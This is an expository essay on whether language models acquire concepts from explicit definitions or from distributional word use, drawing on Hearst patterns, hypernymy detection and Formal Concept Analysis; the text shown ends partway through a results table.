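# Whether language models learn concepts from definitions or from patterns of word use

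## What the definitional and the distributional account claim

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict words by training on a very large body of text. Although nobody gives it a list of categories, a trained model will usually group owls with eagles rather than teapots, and will supply "bird" where a sentence calls for a more general word than "owl" (a hypernym). In that sense, models acquire concepts. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, many psychologists use "concept" to mean a body of information about some sort of thing, which a thinker uses to recognise cases of it and draw inferences about them. This usage suits models well enough. The dispute is over which parts of the text the information comes from.

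Some sentences define a word, but far more simply use it. In *From Tokens to Lattices*, Xiong and Staab (2025) named two hypotheses about which kind of sentence models learn concepts from, and illustrated them with the eagle and the owl. Under the definitional hypothesis, a model learns to group the two birds because its training text contains sentences stating that eagles and owls are raptors, or birds of prey. Under the distributional hypothesis, the model groups them because the same attributes, such as flying and hunting, appear with both in the text, and the word "raptor" need never occur.

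Xiong and Staab side with the distributional hypothesis for two reasons. The first, which they take from *Learning Concept Hierarchies from Text Corpora using Formal Concept Analysis* (Cimiano, Hotho and Staab, 2005), is that writers seldom state basic facts such as "a tiger is a mammal" outside handbooks and encyclopaedias. The word "raptor" is also rare, while "fly" and "hunt" are common. The second is that some groups have no common name. English has no common word for birds that both swim and hunt, so nobody writes sentences defining one, but such birds still form a valid group. Cimiano and colleagues give the example of things people can rent, such as cars, bikes and apartments. It is hard to think of an ordinary noun that covers all of these things and nothing else.

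Both arguments are about language, and one could make them without studying a model. They don't settle much by themselves, because a model can still learn a great deal from a rare sentence if reading it once is enough.

### Harris, Firth and two kinds of co-occurrence

The distributional idea goes back to the American linguist Zellig Harris, who observed in 1954 that words which differ more in meaning tend to differ more in their surroundings. "Oculist" and "eye-doctor" appear in almost identical environments, while "oculist" and "lawyer" share only some. Harris took the amount of difference between environments as a rough guide to the difference in meaning. Lenci and Sahlgren (2023), in *Distributional Semantics*, quote these passages and add that Harris never explicitly formulated the distributional hypothesis. Later researchers turned the correlation into a principle, that words are similar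 in meaning to the extent that they share contexts, and then into a method for extracting meanings from text. Harris also knew of exceptions, such as "bumped into a pole", which an English speaker can say after a small accident or after meeting a Polish person by chance.

The slogan usually quoted with the hypothesis, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps", comes from the British linguist J. R. Firth in 1957. *What company do words keep?* (Brunila and LaViolette, 2022) goes back to the texts and finds that Firth meant something narrower than most people who quote him. He was writing about collocation, the tendency of certain words to turn up together, which he regarded as only one "mode of meaning" among several. His notion of context was much wider and included the speakers, their actions and the objects around them. Researchers in computing have mostly followed Harris's programme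 while quoting Firth's slogan.

*The distributional hypothesis* (Sahlgren, 2008) distinguishes words that occur together from words that occur in similar contexts. In "the wolf is hungry", "wolf" and "hungry" occur near each other, which linguists call a syntagmatic relation. "Hungry" and "thirsty" have a paradigmatic relation because either can complete "the wolf is...", even if they never appear in the same sentence. A program that counts which words occur together will find pairs like "hermetically" and "sealed", while one that compares words by their neighbours will find pairs like "hungry" and "thirsty".

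On the distributional account, a model learns that "owl" and "eagle" are similar because they appear near the same words. Both appear next to "hunts", for example, and this can link them even if no sentence mentions both birds. A statement such as "an owl is a raptor" works more directly, because it puts "owl" and its hypernym, "raptor", in the same sentence.

Shared contexts, though, establish only a broad similarity between words. Simple distributional models cannot tell synonyms from antonyms, a complaint that Sahlgren reports but considers harmless if one wants only a broad notion of similarity. The limitation matters more for categories, because every owl is a bird but most birds are not owls, whereas on the usual measures "owl" is exactly as similar to "bird" as "bird" is to "owl". Xiong and Staab use attributes to capture this asymmetry. In their example, birds are the things that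 fly, have feathers and lay eggs, and eagles are a smaller set of things with all those attributes and some more. They therefore narrow the usual hypothesis to say that concepts are similar to the extent that they share contexts *describing their attributes*. A word like "barn", which often appears near "owl", is a context in Harris's sense but not an attribute of owls.

### What a concept is and where a learner gets it

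The "definitional hypothesis" is easily confused with a much older doctrine, the classical theory of concepts. *The Classical Theory of Concepts* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "the definitional view of concepts" and "definitionism" as other names for that theory. It holds that a concept consists of individually necessary and jointly sufficient conditions. For example, something is a bachelor if and only if it is an unmarried man. The philosopher Panu Raatikainen, in an entry for The Encyclopedia of the Mind, points out that people often conflate two of the theory's claims. The first is that the concept has such a definition, and the second is that anyone who possesses the concept knows the definition.

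The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Concepts* (2005) sets out serious problems for the classical theory. Philosophers have found very few definitions that survive scrutiny. They have been trying to repair the definition of knowledge since 1963 and still do not agree on one. Psychologists have also found that people treat some members of a category as better members than others. For example, people judge apples to be more typical fruit than plums and are quicker to confirm that an apple is a fruit. The classical theory is consistent with these findings but does not explain them. Prototype theory, which grew out of the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's experiments in the 1970s, explains them better. It holds that a thing falls under a concept if it has enough, but not necessarily all, of a set of properties.

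None of this counts against the definitional hypothesis, which concerns only the source from which a learner gets a concept. "A tiger is a mammal" is not a definition in the classical sense, since being a mammal is necessary but not sufficient for being a tiger. A model could learn from that sentence and still end up with a fuzzy prototype of tigers. It could also learn a strict rule for "bachelor" from thousands of sentences that never define the word. Xiong and Staab likewise combine a distributional source with strict concepts. They hold that models learn concepts from patterns of word use, but what they call a formal concept is a set of objects together with exactly the attributes those objects share, such that no other object has all of those attributes. Every object either belongs to the set or doesn't, so their account of what a concept is is much closer to the classical theory than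 to prototype theory.

A definition explains a word using other words, and Raatikainen notes that since Pascal in the seventeenth century, most defenders of the classical theory have granted that some concepts must be primitive. A model that learns from text faces the same problem. It can learn "raptor" from "a raptor is a bird that hunts" only if it can already make some use of "bird" and "hunts", and it can't have learned every such word from a definition. Perhaps a closed circle of definitions could fix the meanings of its own words, but then the model would be learning from how words recur across the circle, which is the distributional account again. So the definitional hypothesis might hold for many words, especially technical ones, but hardly for a whole vocabulary.

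### How training treats a definition

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and they learn by one of two exercises. A masked language model such as BERT, from 2019, fills in a hidden token from the text on both sides of it. Models of the GPT family do next-token prediction: as Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2024), in *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer*, put the difference, they have access only to the text before the token they must supply. In both exercises the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training procedure scores the probability it gave to the right one:

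- masked prediction: loss = −log p(hidden token | all the other tokens)
- next-token prediction: loss = −log p(next token | all the tokens before it)

Suppose the sentence is "the owl hunts mice" and the hidden word is "owl". If the model assigns "owl" a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6, compared with about 0.7 at a probability of 0.5. Training then slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to lower the loss, and moves on to other text. Some of those numbers make up the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example "I just took my __ to the vet", where "cat" and "dog" fit equally well. Because the same predictions succeed for both words, training tends to give them similar embeddings.

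Nothing marks "an owl is a raptor" as a definition. A masked model will at some point have to predict "raptor" or "owl" from the rest of the sentence, and the loss formula is the same as for the sentence about the owl and the mice. (With next-token prediction, word order matters. The sentence trains the model to predict "raptor" from "an owl is a", but the model needs other sentences, such as "raptors such as owls", to learn the reverse.) A definition is therefore one more context in which the word occurs. Harris defined the distribution of an element as "the total of all environments in which it occurs", which implies that a word's distribution includes its dictionary entry.

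The central difficulty in comparing the two accounts is that, if the distributional hypothesis means only that models learn words from their contexts, it is true of every language model by construction. In an argument roughly along these lines, Zimmerman and colleagues reason that models receive only one-dimensional sequences of symbols, so distribution must be able to convey whatever they know, and the hypothesis is therefore sufficient for "reasonably human-like language performance". That may well be right as an answer to people who doubt that patterns of words can carry so much. But it doesn't help decide between the two accounts, because a model that had learned everything it knows from a dictionary would support the conclusion just as well.

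Two recent methods for adding new words to a trained model differ mainly in the text they use for training. Both freeze the model and adjust only the embeddings of the new words. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) trains these embeddings on responses that exhibit the intended concept, contrasted with responses that do not, and cites Firth's distributional hypothesis as the core of the method. *Concept Tokens* (2026) trains them only on definitions.

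The dispute is therefore about whether models learn concepts from explicit statements, which define a term or name its category, or from all other sentences. The distinction is not perfectly clean, because a full definition usually lists attributes as well. Raatikainen's example for "tiger", for instance, includes its stripes, four legs and diet. "Owls hunt at night" is also a general statement that one might find in an encyclopaedia, but it counts as distributional evidence because it names no category.

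Whether text alone is enough for meaning is a separate question, and either account of how models learn concepts could be true whatever the answer. In *Word Meaning in Minds and Machines*, Lake and Murphy (2021) argue that word meanings also need grounding in perception and action. In *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, Cheng and Cotterell (2026) prove an upper bound on how reliably any system can recover a speaker's intended meaning from the utterance alone.

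### Four predictions on which the accounts can differ

1. What happens when explicit statements are missing. Suppose someone deletes from the training text every sentence that defines "owl" or names its category, and trains a model on what is left. If explicit statements do the teaching, the model should lose the category; if ordinary use does, very little should change. An unchanged model would still not show that such statements do nothing in normal training, because each source might be enough without the other. The deletion also has to be thorough, since a passing phrase like "owls and other raptors" names the category too.

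2. Whether models learn concepts that have no name. If a model treats the swimming, hunting birds as a group, it cannot owe this to sentences that name the group. It might owe it to something less interesting, however. A model that has learned separately which birds swim and which birds hunt can combine the two lists when a question calls for it, without having formed any such concept beforehand.

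3. Whether category membership acts as a rule or by degrees. "A penguin is a bird" makes penguins birds as fully as robins. Overlap in contexts comes in amounts, so a model that relies on it should treat the penguin as a poorer sort of bird and be less ready to extend to it what it has learned about birds in general. This is probably the weakest of the four tests, given that the source of a concept does not fix its structure. Xiong and Staab get sharp categories out of graded probabilities simply by applying a cut-off. People, who have surely met plenty of explicit statements, still rate apples above plums, and yet they also insist that a dog which a surgeon has altered to look like a raccoon is a dog.

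4. How much one definition teaches. On the definitional account a single good definition should do a lot for a word the model has never met, while on the distributional account the model should need to meet the word in many sentences. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) reports an experiment with invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. Showing the model DeepSeek V4 Flash the source definition raised its accuracy on questions about the terms from 70% to 97%. That is a large effect for so little text. But the definition stood in front of the model as it answered, and the model already had a full vocabulary with which to interpret it. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict words at all, is a different situation. A closer test of the definitional hypothesis would put the definition into the training text and ask the questions later,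 with the definition out of sight.

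## Searching text for explicit statements of category

Models can learn categories from explicit statements only if their training text contains enough such statements. Xiong and Staab's main argument for the distributional hypothesis is that it probably contains too few. The argument predates modern language models and comes from researchers who tried to build concept hierarchies automatically by searching text for phrases that identify what kind of thing something is.

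### Why writers might leave basic facts unsaid

In *Background and Foreground Knowledge in Dynamic Ontology Construction* (2003), Brewster, Ciravegna and Wilks thought that a program mostly couldn't build an ontology, a formal map of the concepts in a field, from the field's own texts. A writer assumes that readers already share the background and uses the text to adjust it, by adding or removing a link between concepts or by naming something new. Someone writing about motor neurons for other biologists won't explain that neurons are cells. The background is therefore "rarely explicitly stated in a text", and a program that looks for it there will find little.

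They allowed for exceptions such as introductory textbooks, manuals and glossaries, which have to supply background knowledge because their readers may not have it. Writers also tend to define a term when they first introduce it or borrow it from another discipline. Research papers should contain the fewest statements of basic knowledge, because their purpose is to change what a community already believes.

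To test this, Brewster and colleagues took ten pairs of terms from the Gene Ontology, a hand-built hierarchy of biological terms. The pairs included ligase, which is a kind of enzyme, and conotoxin, which is a kind of neurotoxin. They found no clear statement of any of the ten relationships in 1,300 genetics articles from the journal *Nature*. They found six on the open web, two in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and three in Britannica's dictionary.

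That is weaker support than it looks. Five of the ten narrower terms, including "holin" and "histolysis", never occur in the *Nature* articles, so a distributional learner would have no contexts for them either. Another pair, which makes vasoconstriction a kind of circulation, seemed to the researchers to be a plain mistake in the ontology. In other cases, web pages gave a different category from the ontology's. For example, they described aminopeptidase as an enzyme, whereas the ontology lists it as a peptidase. The ligase pair is better evidence, because "ligase" occurs 92 times in the articles and "enzyme" 672 times, but the two occur near each other only twice. The researchers called their figures merely indicative.

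Two years later, Cimiano and colleagues used the argument to introduce their own method of building hierarchies from the verbs that nouns occur with. They wrote that "it seems" the more technical and specialised a text is, the less basic knowledge it states, though they too made an exception for textbooks and reference works. Further on, they described phrases that name a category as "very rare", but they did not count them.

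Xiong and Staab cite the 2005 paper for the broader claim that definitions are infrequent in conversation and in all text outside Wikipedia and handbooks. The 2005 paper doesn't address conversation, and its reasoning doesn't obviously carry over, because it depends on writer and reader sharing background knowledge. Specialists writing for each other have that shared background, but a parent talking to a small child doesn't, and a journalist explaining a court ruling to the public often doesn't. Xiong and Staab's remark that "raptor" is a rare word is also an appeal to intuition. The broader claim may still be true, but supporting it would require counting how often definitions occur.

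### Hearst patterns

Writers also state a thing's category in sentences that aren't meant to define it. *Automatic Acquisition of Hyponyms from Large Text Corpora* (Hearst, 1992) quotes an encyclopaedia sentence that begins "The bow lute, such as the Bambara ndang" and goes on to describe how people play the instrument. A reader who has never heard of a ndang can tell from this sentence that it is a kind of bow lute. Hearst listed six fixed phrases that indicate categories in this way, now known as Hearst patterns.

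| Pattern | Example from the encyclopaedia | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| X such as Y | "The bow lute, such as the Bambara ndang" | a ndang is a bow lute |
| such X as Y | "such authors as Herrick, Goldsmith, and Shakespeare" | Herrick is an author |
| Y or other X | "Bruises, wounds, broken bones or other injuries" | a bruise is an injury |
| Y and other X | "temples, treasuries, and other important civic buildings" | a temple is a civic building |
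| X including Y | "common-law countries, including Canada and England" | Canada is a common-law country |
| X especially Y | "European countries, especially France, England, and Spain" | France is a European country |

Hearst noticed the first three phrases while reading and found the others by starting from a word and its known category, such as "England" and "country". The method is to find sentences in which the two words appear close together, note the words that join them, and use any promising phrase to search for new pairs. The pair "England" and "country" led to "and other" and "including", and the pair "tank" and "vehicle" led to "especially".

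Brewster and colleagues count Hearst patterns as explicit statements of category, and they expect such statements to be rare because people don't tell readers what they already know. This reasoning applies much better to definitions than to asides. A journalist wouldn't tell readers that England is a country, but could easily use a Hearst pattern like "countries such as England" in passing.

The table also bears on Xiong and Staab's other argument, that some groups cannot be defined because they have no name. "Common-law country" and "important civic building" are not words one would look up in a dictionary, but a writer who needs to refer to such a group can put a phrase together. A writer could likewise use "birds that swim and hunt, such as penguins", though it is unclear how often anyone does so.

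Hearst wrote a program that searched for "such as". It found the phrase in 7,067 sentences in 8.6 million words of an American encyclopaedia and 3,178 sentences in about 20 million words of the *New York Times*, or roughly 820 and 160 sentences per million words. The program discarded most of these sentences because it accepted only nouns without modifiers, and would have rejected "broken bones". After this filter, 152 category relations remained from the encyclopaedia and 46 from the newspaper, or about 18 and 2 per million words. When Hearst relaxed the filter slightly to admit two-word phrases, the encyclopaedia's total rose to 330.

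Such statements were several times more frequent in the encyclopaedia than in the newspaper, as one would expect from the rarity argument. But the newspaper had them too, and these numbers cover only matches for one of the six phrases that passed a strict filter.

Hearst compared the relations with WordNet, a hand-built database that links English words by category. Both words were in WordNet for 106 of the 152 relations, and WordNet already contained 61 of those 106, or 58%. Cimiano and colleagues later cite this figure as the method's precision, which is a little unfair because it measures only agreement with WordNet. WordNet was small at the time and lacked some correct relations, such as Cuba and Vietnam being countries. Some of the relations Hearst found were poor, such as a king being an institution, an aircraft being a target, and a certain bird being a "species", which is true of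 no individual bird. Hearst judged the quality high overall, without giving a percentage.

The more serious problem is sparsity, because a pattern search can find a relation between two words only if some text uses both in one of the right phrases. Cimiano and colleagues describe the method as fairly precise but with very low recall, meaning it misses most of the true relations. Hearst's partial answer was that a pattern search needs only one good sentence, whereas a statistical method needs many occurrences of a word before its contexts become informative.

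Searching more text also helps. Seitner et al. (2016) ran patterns of this kind over Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, and extracted more than 400 million category relations. According to *CASE* (2019), which reuses the data, they came from 2.1 billion pages, or about one relation for every five pages. *Large-scale Taxonomy Induction Using Entity and Word Embeddings* (2021) treats the collection as having high coverage but low precision, since both the pages and the patterns are rough. Brewster and colleagues had met the same problem when they searched the web for "chaperone" in its biological sense. They found a helper protein, but also a responsible female adult and "a dangerous, freethinking individual".

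### Patterns against distributional methods

The two kinds of evidence can be compared directly in hypernymy detection, where a program must decide whether one word, such as "bird", names a category that includes another, such as "owl". Pattern-based programs use the pairs that Hearst patterns have extracted. Distributional programs instead compare the contexts in which each word occurs.

Similarity alone can't show which of two words is broader, because it is the same in both directions. Many distributional programs rely instead on the distributional inclusion hypothesis, which holds that the contexts of a narrow term should be roughly a subset of the contexts of a broader one. For example, cats sleep, eat and have kittens, and writers can say all of this of animals. Animals also gallop and lay eggs, which writers don't say of cats. This difference suggests that "animal" is the broader word.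 The hypothesis holds only roughly because people don't use general words everywhere they could. They write that the cat purred, but hardly ever that the animal purred.

A systematic comparison in 2018 found that the patterns performed better than distributional methods. *When Hearst Is not Enough* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2020), which reused the comparison's data and tests, describes distributional methods as more widely applicable but inferior overall. In the 2018 comparison, the patterns yielded 431,000 distinct pairs, involving 243,000 terms, from text that included the news archive Gigaword. *Inferring Concept Hierarchies from Text Corpora via Hyperbolic Embeddings* (2019), which works with an extraction of the same size, reports about 4.5 million matches in total, or around ten per pair on average.

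The simplest pattern-based program scores a pair by how often it turned up. If w(x, y) is the number of times the patterns matched x as a kind of y, and W is the number of matches altogether, then

p(x, y) = w(x, y) / W

This favours words that are common in general. A second version therefore asks how much more often the pair occurs than chance predicts:

PPMI(x, y) = max(0, log [p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y))])

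where p(x) is the share of all matches that have x as the narrower word, and p(y) the share that have y as the broader one. Both versions give zero to any pair that no phrase ever joined. To get round this, a third version arranges the scores in a large table, with narrower words as rows and broader words as columns, and compresses the table by a standard technique called singular value decomposition. Each word ends up with a short list of numbers, and the score of a pair depends on how well the two lists match. "Dog" can now get a good score with "animal" even if the text never joined them, provided that it joined "dog" to other categories that usually go with "animal".

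There were three kinds of tests. In the first, a program had to rank true category pairs above false ones in five sets of word pairs. In the second, it had to identify which of two words was broader, and in the third, it had to score how strongly one thing counts as a kind of another. The version that combines PPMI with compression was generally the strongest of the pattern-based programs.

The pattern-based program did better than the distributional one, even though it used only the few sentences that name a category, while the distributional program could draw on every sentence in which a word occurs. If ordinary use carried most of the recoverable information about categories, the distributional program should have won easily. The result suggests that, for this particular relation, a few direct statements are more useful than a great deal of indirect evidence, at least to programs this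 simple. A language model also takes account of word order and whole sentences, so it may well get more out of ordinary use than a program that counts neighbouring words.

The two approaches also overlap more than their labels suggest. The compression step infers that dogs are animals from the words that occur with "dog" across many patterns, which is distributional reasoning applied to explicit statements. Distributional methods can also draw on explicit statements. Roller and Erk (2016), in *Relations such as Hypernymy*, examined an existing distributional program that seemed to detect categories and found that it relied heavily on Hearst patterns. This is possible because "animals such as" is one of the contexts in which "cats" occurs. The program had learned to use the phrase without being told to look for it, and Roller and Erk went on to build a better program around the same behaviour.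 The success of a method that uses all contexts therefore does not necessarily show that categories can be learned from contexts that do not name them.

Yu and colleagues then looked at where patterns fail. Compression can fill in a missing pair only if both words have appeared in some pattern. Nearly all of the 10,000 most frequent nouns had done so, but coverage fell away for rarer nouns. They estimate that a noun drawn at random from running text has a 19.9% chance of being absent from every extracted pair. For two nouns drawn independently, the chance that at least one is absent is 1 − (1 − 0.199)², or about 36%. In the existing tests, the share of pairs with at least one absent word ranged from about 3% to 67%.

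Earlier pattern-based programs answered "no" to all of these pairs. This worked well on a test called BLESS, where only 44 of the 1,829 unreachable pairs were true category pairs. In the test with the 67% gap, however, about a fifth of the unreachable pairs were true, and a program that answered "no" to all of them would have missed more than 7,000 true pairs.

Yu and colleagues addressed this by combining the two methods. They trained a distributional program to reproduce the pattern-based program's scores using only the contexts of each word, then used it for words that had never appeared in a pattern. The combination did better than patterns alone. Their example of a word that patterns might miss is "crocodile", which the program can judge by how similarly it is used to words whose categories are stated in the text. This suggests that explicit statements can be useful without covering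 every word. A program could learn from them how members of a category are used in ordinary text, then apply that to words the statements leave out. Neither hypothesis, as Xiong and Staab describe them, combines explicit statements and ordinary use in quite this way.

### How many definitions a large corpus could hold

Knowing what share of sentences in ordinary text, or in the text that companies use for pretraining, define a term would settle much of this. Brewster, Cimiano, Xiong and their co-authors all argue without that figure. The nearest figures come from collections that researchers assembled to train programs to recognise definitions, where the shares are high. *DSC IIT-ISM at SemEval-2020 Task 6* (2020) lists three such collections. The largest, DEFT, has 11,004 positive annotations in 23,746 sentences, or 46%, and the other two have 40% and 33%.

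These figures are not reliable estimates for ordinary text. DEFT consists of textbooks and some legal contracts, and *SemEval-2020 Task 6* (2020) explains that DEFT's compilers took only three-sentence windows around likely terms from the textbooks, which favored passages with definitions. DEFT is more useful for showing the limits of pattern counts. In roughly half of its term-definition pairs, the definition crosses a sentence boundary or has some other complicated structure. A search for "X is a Y" would miss many of those, so a low count from such a search does not mean that definitions are equally scarce.

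Suppose a corpus has 15 trillion tokens, its sentences average 20 tokens, and one sentence in every 10,000 is a defining sentence. The corpus would then contain 75 million defining sentences. All three inputs are assumptions, so this is an illustration rather than a measurement.

- 15 trillion tokens ÷ 20 = 750 billion sentences
- 750 billion sentences ÷ 10,000 = 75 million definitions

One in 10,000 is a guess, but Hearst's counts suggest that it is plausible if naming a category is enough to count. At 20 words per sentence, the newspaper text has about a million sentences, so the 46 relations amount to one in 22,000. For the encyclopaedia, the figure is about one in 2,800. Both figures come from a single phrase and the strictest filter. The 400 million relations from Common Crawl, though noisy, also show that numbers of this size are realistic. Definitions can be a tiny share of text and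 still far outnumber the entries in any dictionary.

However, the definitions would be spread less evenly than an average suggests. Suppose there are ten million concepts and the number of definitions follows Zipf's law, so that the second most popular concept gets half as many as the first, and the third gets a third as many. Then the 75 million definitions would give the thousandth concept about 4,500 and the hundred-thousandth about 45. More than half of the ten million would get less than one on average. Many of the definitions would also be copies, since, as Brewster and colleagues complained, people on the web repeat each other. Rare words appear less often in ordinary sentences too, but there are 9,999 other sentences for every defining one, so a word that nobody defines could still occur in thousands of sentences.

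Reference works don't follow Zipf's law, though. Ranasinghe, Plum and colleagues (2020), in *RGCL at SemEval-2020 Task 6*, point out that the first sentence of a Wikipedia article usually defines its subject, and an obscure enzyme gets one such sentence just as a tiger does. Rare technical terms therefore probably have the most definitions relative to ordinary uses. Common nouns appear in so many asides that search patterns find an explicit statement of category for nearly all of them. Words in between are the most likely to have no such statement, because they are too uncommon to appear in many asides and too unremarkable to have their own article.

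## A hierarchy of concepts built from verbs and their nouns

Even if a text never mentions what kind of thing a car is, it probably mentions what people do with cars, such as driving, renting and booking them. Other things that people drive, rent and book are likely to resemble cars in some way. Cimiano and colleagues built their 2005 method on this idea. They expected texts to contain few statements of basic knowledge, so their program builds its hierarchies from verbs alone.

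The program is given the nouns that matter in a field, such as "hotel" and "excursion", and only has to arrange them from general to specific.

### From sentences to a table

The text first goes through a parser, a program that works out the grammar of each sentence. For every verb, the parser identifies the subject, the object and any noun that a preposition attaches to the verb. From the sentence "The museum houses an impressive collection of medieval and modern art", the program keeps only two pairs: "museum" as the subject of "house", and "collection" as its object. It reduces each word to its base form, so that "houses" and "housed" count as the same verb.

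None of these pairs contains two nouns, so neither "a car is a vehicle" nor "vehicles such as cars" can connect "car" with "vehicle" in the program's data. The distributional program that Roller and Erk examined had come to rely on phrases like "such as", but this one can't. It is therefore an unusually clear example of learning from use, although the researchers didn't design it to test the two accounts.

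Many of the pairs are useless. Parsers make mistakes, and some verbs, such as "have", go with almost any noun. The program therefore gives each pair a weight, which is the share of the verb's uses that involve the noun:

weight(noun, verb) = (times the noun fills that slot of the verb) / (times any noun fills it)

Suppose "rent" has an object 2,000 times in the text, and that object is "apartment" 100 times and "basilica" once. The weight is 0.05 for "apartment" and 0.0005 for "basilica". The program keeps only pairs whose weight is above a threshold. A threshold of 0.005 gave the best match for tourism, and it removes "basilica" as an object of "rent" but keeps "apartment". This weight favours common nouns, because a rare noun can hardly make up one in 200 of the objects of a verb like "see" or "have". Cimiano and colleagues also tried two more elaborate weights, one of which corrects for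 how common the noun is, but their results barely changed.

The remaining pairs form a table with nouns as rows and verbs as columns. If "apartment" remains as an object of "rent", apartments have the attribute "rentable". The weights are no longer used at this point, and each cell is either marked or empty.

### Formal Concept Analysis

The program turns the table into a hierarchy using Formal Concept Analysis, a branch of mathematics that Rudolf Wille and colleagues in Darmstadt began developing in the early 1980s. Xiong and Staab later applied it to neural language models. Cimiano and colleagues explain the method with a small table about tourism, which they filled in from their own knowledge.

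| | bookable | rentable | driveable | rideable | joinable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hotel | × | | | | |
| apartment | × | × | | | |
| car | × | × | × | | |
| bike | × | × | × | × | |
| excursion | × | | | | × |
| trip | × | | | | × |

A table like this is a formal context. It consists of a set of objects G, a set of attributes M, and a relation I that records which objects have which attributes. (The letters G and M come from the German words *Gegenstand* and *Merkmal*.) Two operations lead back and forth between objects and attributes. For any set of objects A and any set of attributes B,

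- A′ = all the attributes that every object in A has
- B′ = all the objects that have every attribute in B

The pair (A, B) is a formal concept if A′ = B and B′ = A. This means that B contains exactly the attributes shared by all objects in A, and no object outside A has all of those attributes.

If A = {apartment, car, bike}, then A′ = {bookable, rentable}. All three objects have both attributes, and they share no others because apartments are not driveable. Apartment, car and bike are also the only objects that are both bookable and rentable, so these three objects and two attributes form a formal concept.

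Apartment and car alone do not form a concept. The only attributes they share are "bookable" and "rentable", but a bike has both as well, so the definition requires the concept to include all three objects.

Working through the whole table gives six formal concepts:

| Objects | Attributes |
|---|---|
| all six | bookable |
| apartment, car, bike | bookable, rentable |
| car, bike | bookable, rentable, driveable |
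| bike | bookable, rentable, driveable, rideable |
| excursion, trip | bookable, joinable |
| none | all five |

One concept lies below another if its objects are a subset of the other's:

(A₁, B₁) ≤ (A₂, B₂) if and only if A₁ ⊆ A₂, which is equivalent to B₂ ⊆ B₁

So the driveable things lie below the rentable things, which lie below the bookable things. Excursions and trips form a branch under "bookable", separate from the rentable things. The six concepts, ordered this way, form the concept lattice.

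Ordinary similarity measures cannot produce an order like this because they are the same in both directions. Formal Concept Analysis gets a direction from the same kind of evidence by checking whether one set of attributes contains another. But the table has to be right. If the text never mentioned renting an apartment, the concept of apartment, car and bike would disappear, and the apartment would move up beside the hotel.

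Two small changes turn the lattice into a more conventional hierarchy. The program removes the empty concept at the bottom and attaches each noun to the most specific concept that contains it. It then deletes any concept that covers the same nouns as something directly below it. This removes "rideable", because the bike is the only rideable thing in the table.

### Groups that have no noun

The groups in the resulting hierarchy are named after verbs, where a reader would expect nouns. Cimiano and colleagues point out that "joinable" could become "activity", "driveable" could become "vehicle" and "rideable" could become "two-wheeled vehicle", but they could not find a similar replacement for "rentable". The "rentable" group is still usable. A tourist office might want a list of everything visitors can rent, and "every bike is rentable" is as true and precise as "every bike is a vehicle".

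People often use groups like this. In *Ad hoc categories*, Barsalou (1983) studied categories that people put together to achieve a goal, such as "things to sell at a garage sale". His subjects found some members better examples than others, just as clearly as they do with fruit or furniture. The main difference was that the ad hoc categories were much less established in memory, and people seem to build them when they need them.

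Barsalou's categories can also group things that more obvious categories separate. The things to take from a burning house might include the children, the dog, a stereo and a blanket. A program that groups nouns by overall similarity would put the dog with other mammals and probably never with the stereo. Formal Concept Analysis allows an object to belong to several concepts that do not contain one another, so it could put the dog in both groups if the text used a verb such as "rescue" with all four nouns.

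This supports Xiong and Staab's argument that a learner can find groups that no sentence defines by name, although "rentable" is a weaker example than it looks. English has no noun for rentable things, but the program finds the group only because the verb "rent" is in the text. The same is true of every group in the tourism hierarchy, because each corresponds to a single verb. Birds that both swim and hunt are a better example. If some birds in a table swim but don't hunt and others hunt but don't swim, the birds that do both will form their own concept, which has neither a noun nor a single verb.

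However, the method lists every combination of attributes that fits the definition, and in the worst case the number of these combinations grows exponentially with the size of the table. A group's presence in the lattice therefore doesn't show that anyone had already formed it, and Barsalou's results suggest that people often haven't.

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a nameless category that starts out serving a goal can become so important that a language gets a word for it. "Food", for example, covers apples, salmon and baked goods only because people eat them. Writers also signal nameless groups by ending a list with phrases such as "and stuff" or "or whatever", and linguists have used these phrases to detect such groups automatically. The phrases are similar to the Hearst pattern "and other", except that the reader has to guess the category.

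### How much of a hierarchy the verbs recovered

Cimiano and colleagues compared their program's output with two hierarchies built by hand. An experienced ontology engineer made the tourism hierarchy, which has 293 concepts. The finance hierarchy, which has 1,223 concepts, came from a project on German web texts, so the researchers had to add some of the English labels.

For finance, the program processed more than 185 million tokens of Reuters news from 1987. For tourism, it processed over 118 million tokens from two travel websites and the British National Corpus, a general collection of English. The British National Corpus must have supplied most of the tourism text, because an earlier trial on text from the same two websites had only about a million words. In that trial, which used only verbs and their objects, the program found no usable pairs for "excursion" and left it out. The tourism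 result therefore depends heavily on ordinary English, although the argument for the method was about specialised texts.

A learned group has no proper name, so one can't simply check whether its label is correct. The researchers instead compared the nouns under each group with the nouns under each category in the reference hierarchy. The overlap between two sets is the number of nouns they share, divided by the number that appear in either:

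overlap(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

Each learned group gets the overlap with its best match in the reference hierarchy, and the average over all learned groups is the precision. Recall is the same calculation in reverse, starting from the reference categories. The F-measure combines the two:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the tourism example, suppose the reference categories are activity, object to rent, vehicle and two-wheeled vehicle, and the program has found every group except "rideable". The first three categories have perfect matches. The fourth contains only the bike, and the closest learned group contains the car and the bike, an overlap of 1/2. Recall is therefore (1 + 1 + 1 + 1/2) / 4 = 87.5%. Precision is still 100%, and the F-measure is 93.3%.

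The real scores were much lower. The table also gives the results for clustering, the usual alternative. Three of the four clustering programs start with every noun in its own group and repeatedly merge the two most similar groups. They judge how similar two groups are by the closest pair of nouns between them (single linkage), the most distant pair (complete linkage) or the average over all pairs (average linkage). The fourth, bisecting k-means, starts with all the nouns in one group and repeatedly splits a group in two.

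| Method | Tourism: precision | recall | F | Finance: precision | recall | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal Concept Analysis | 29.3% | 65.5% | 40.5% | 29.9% | 37.1% | 33.1% |
| Complete linkage | 34.7% | 32.0% | 33.3% | 24.6% | 25.7% | 25.1% |
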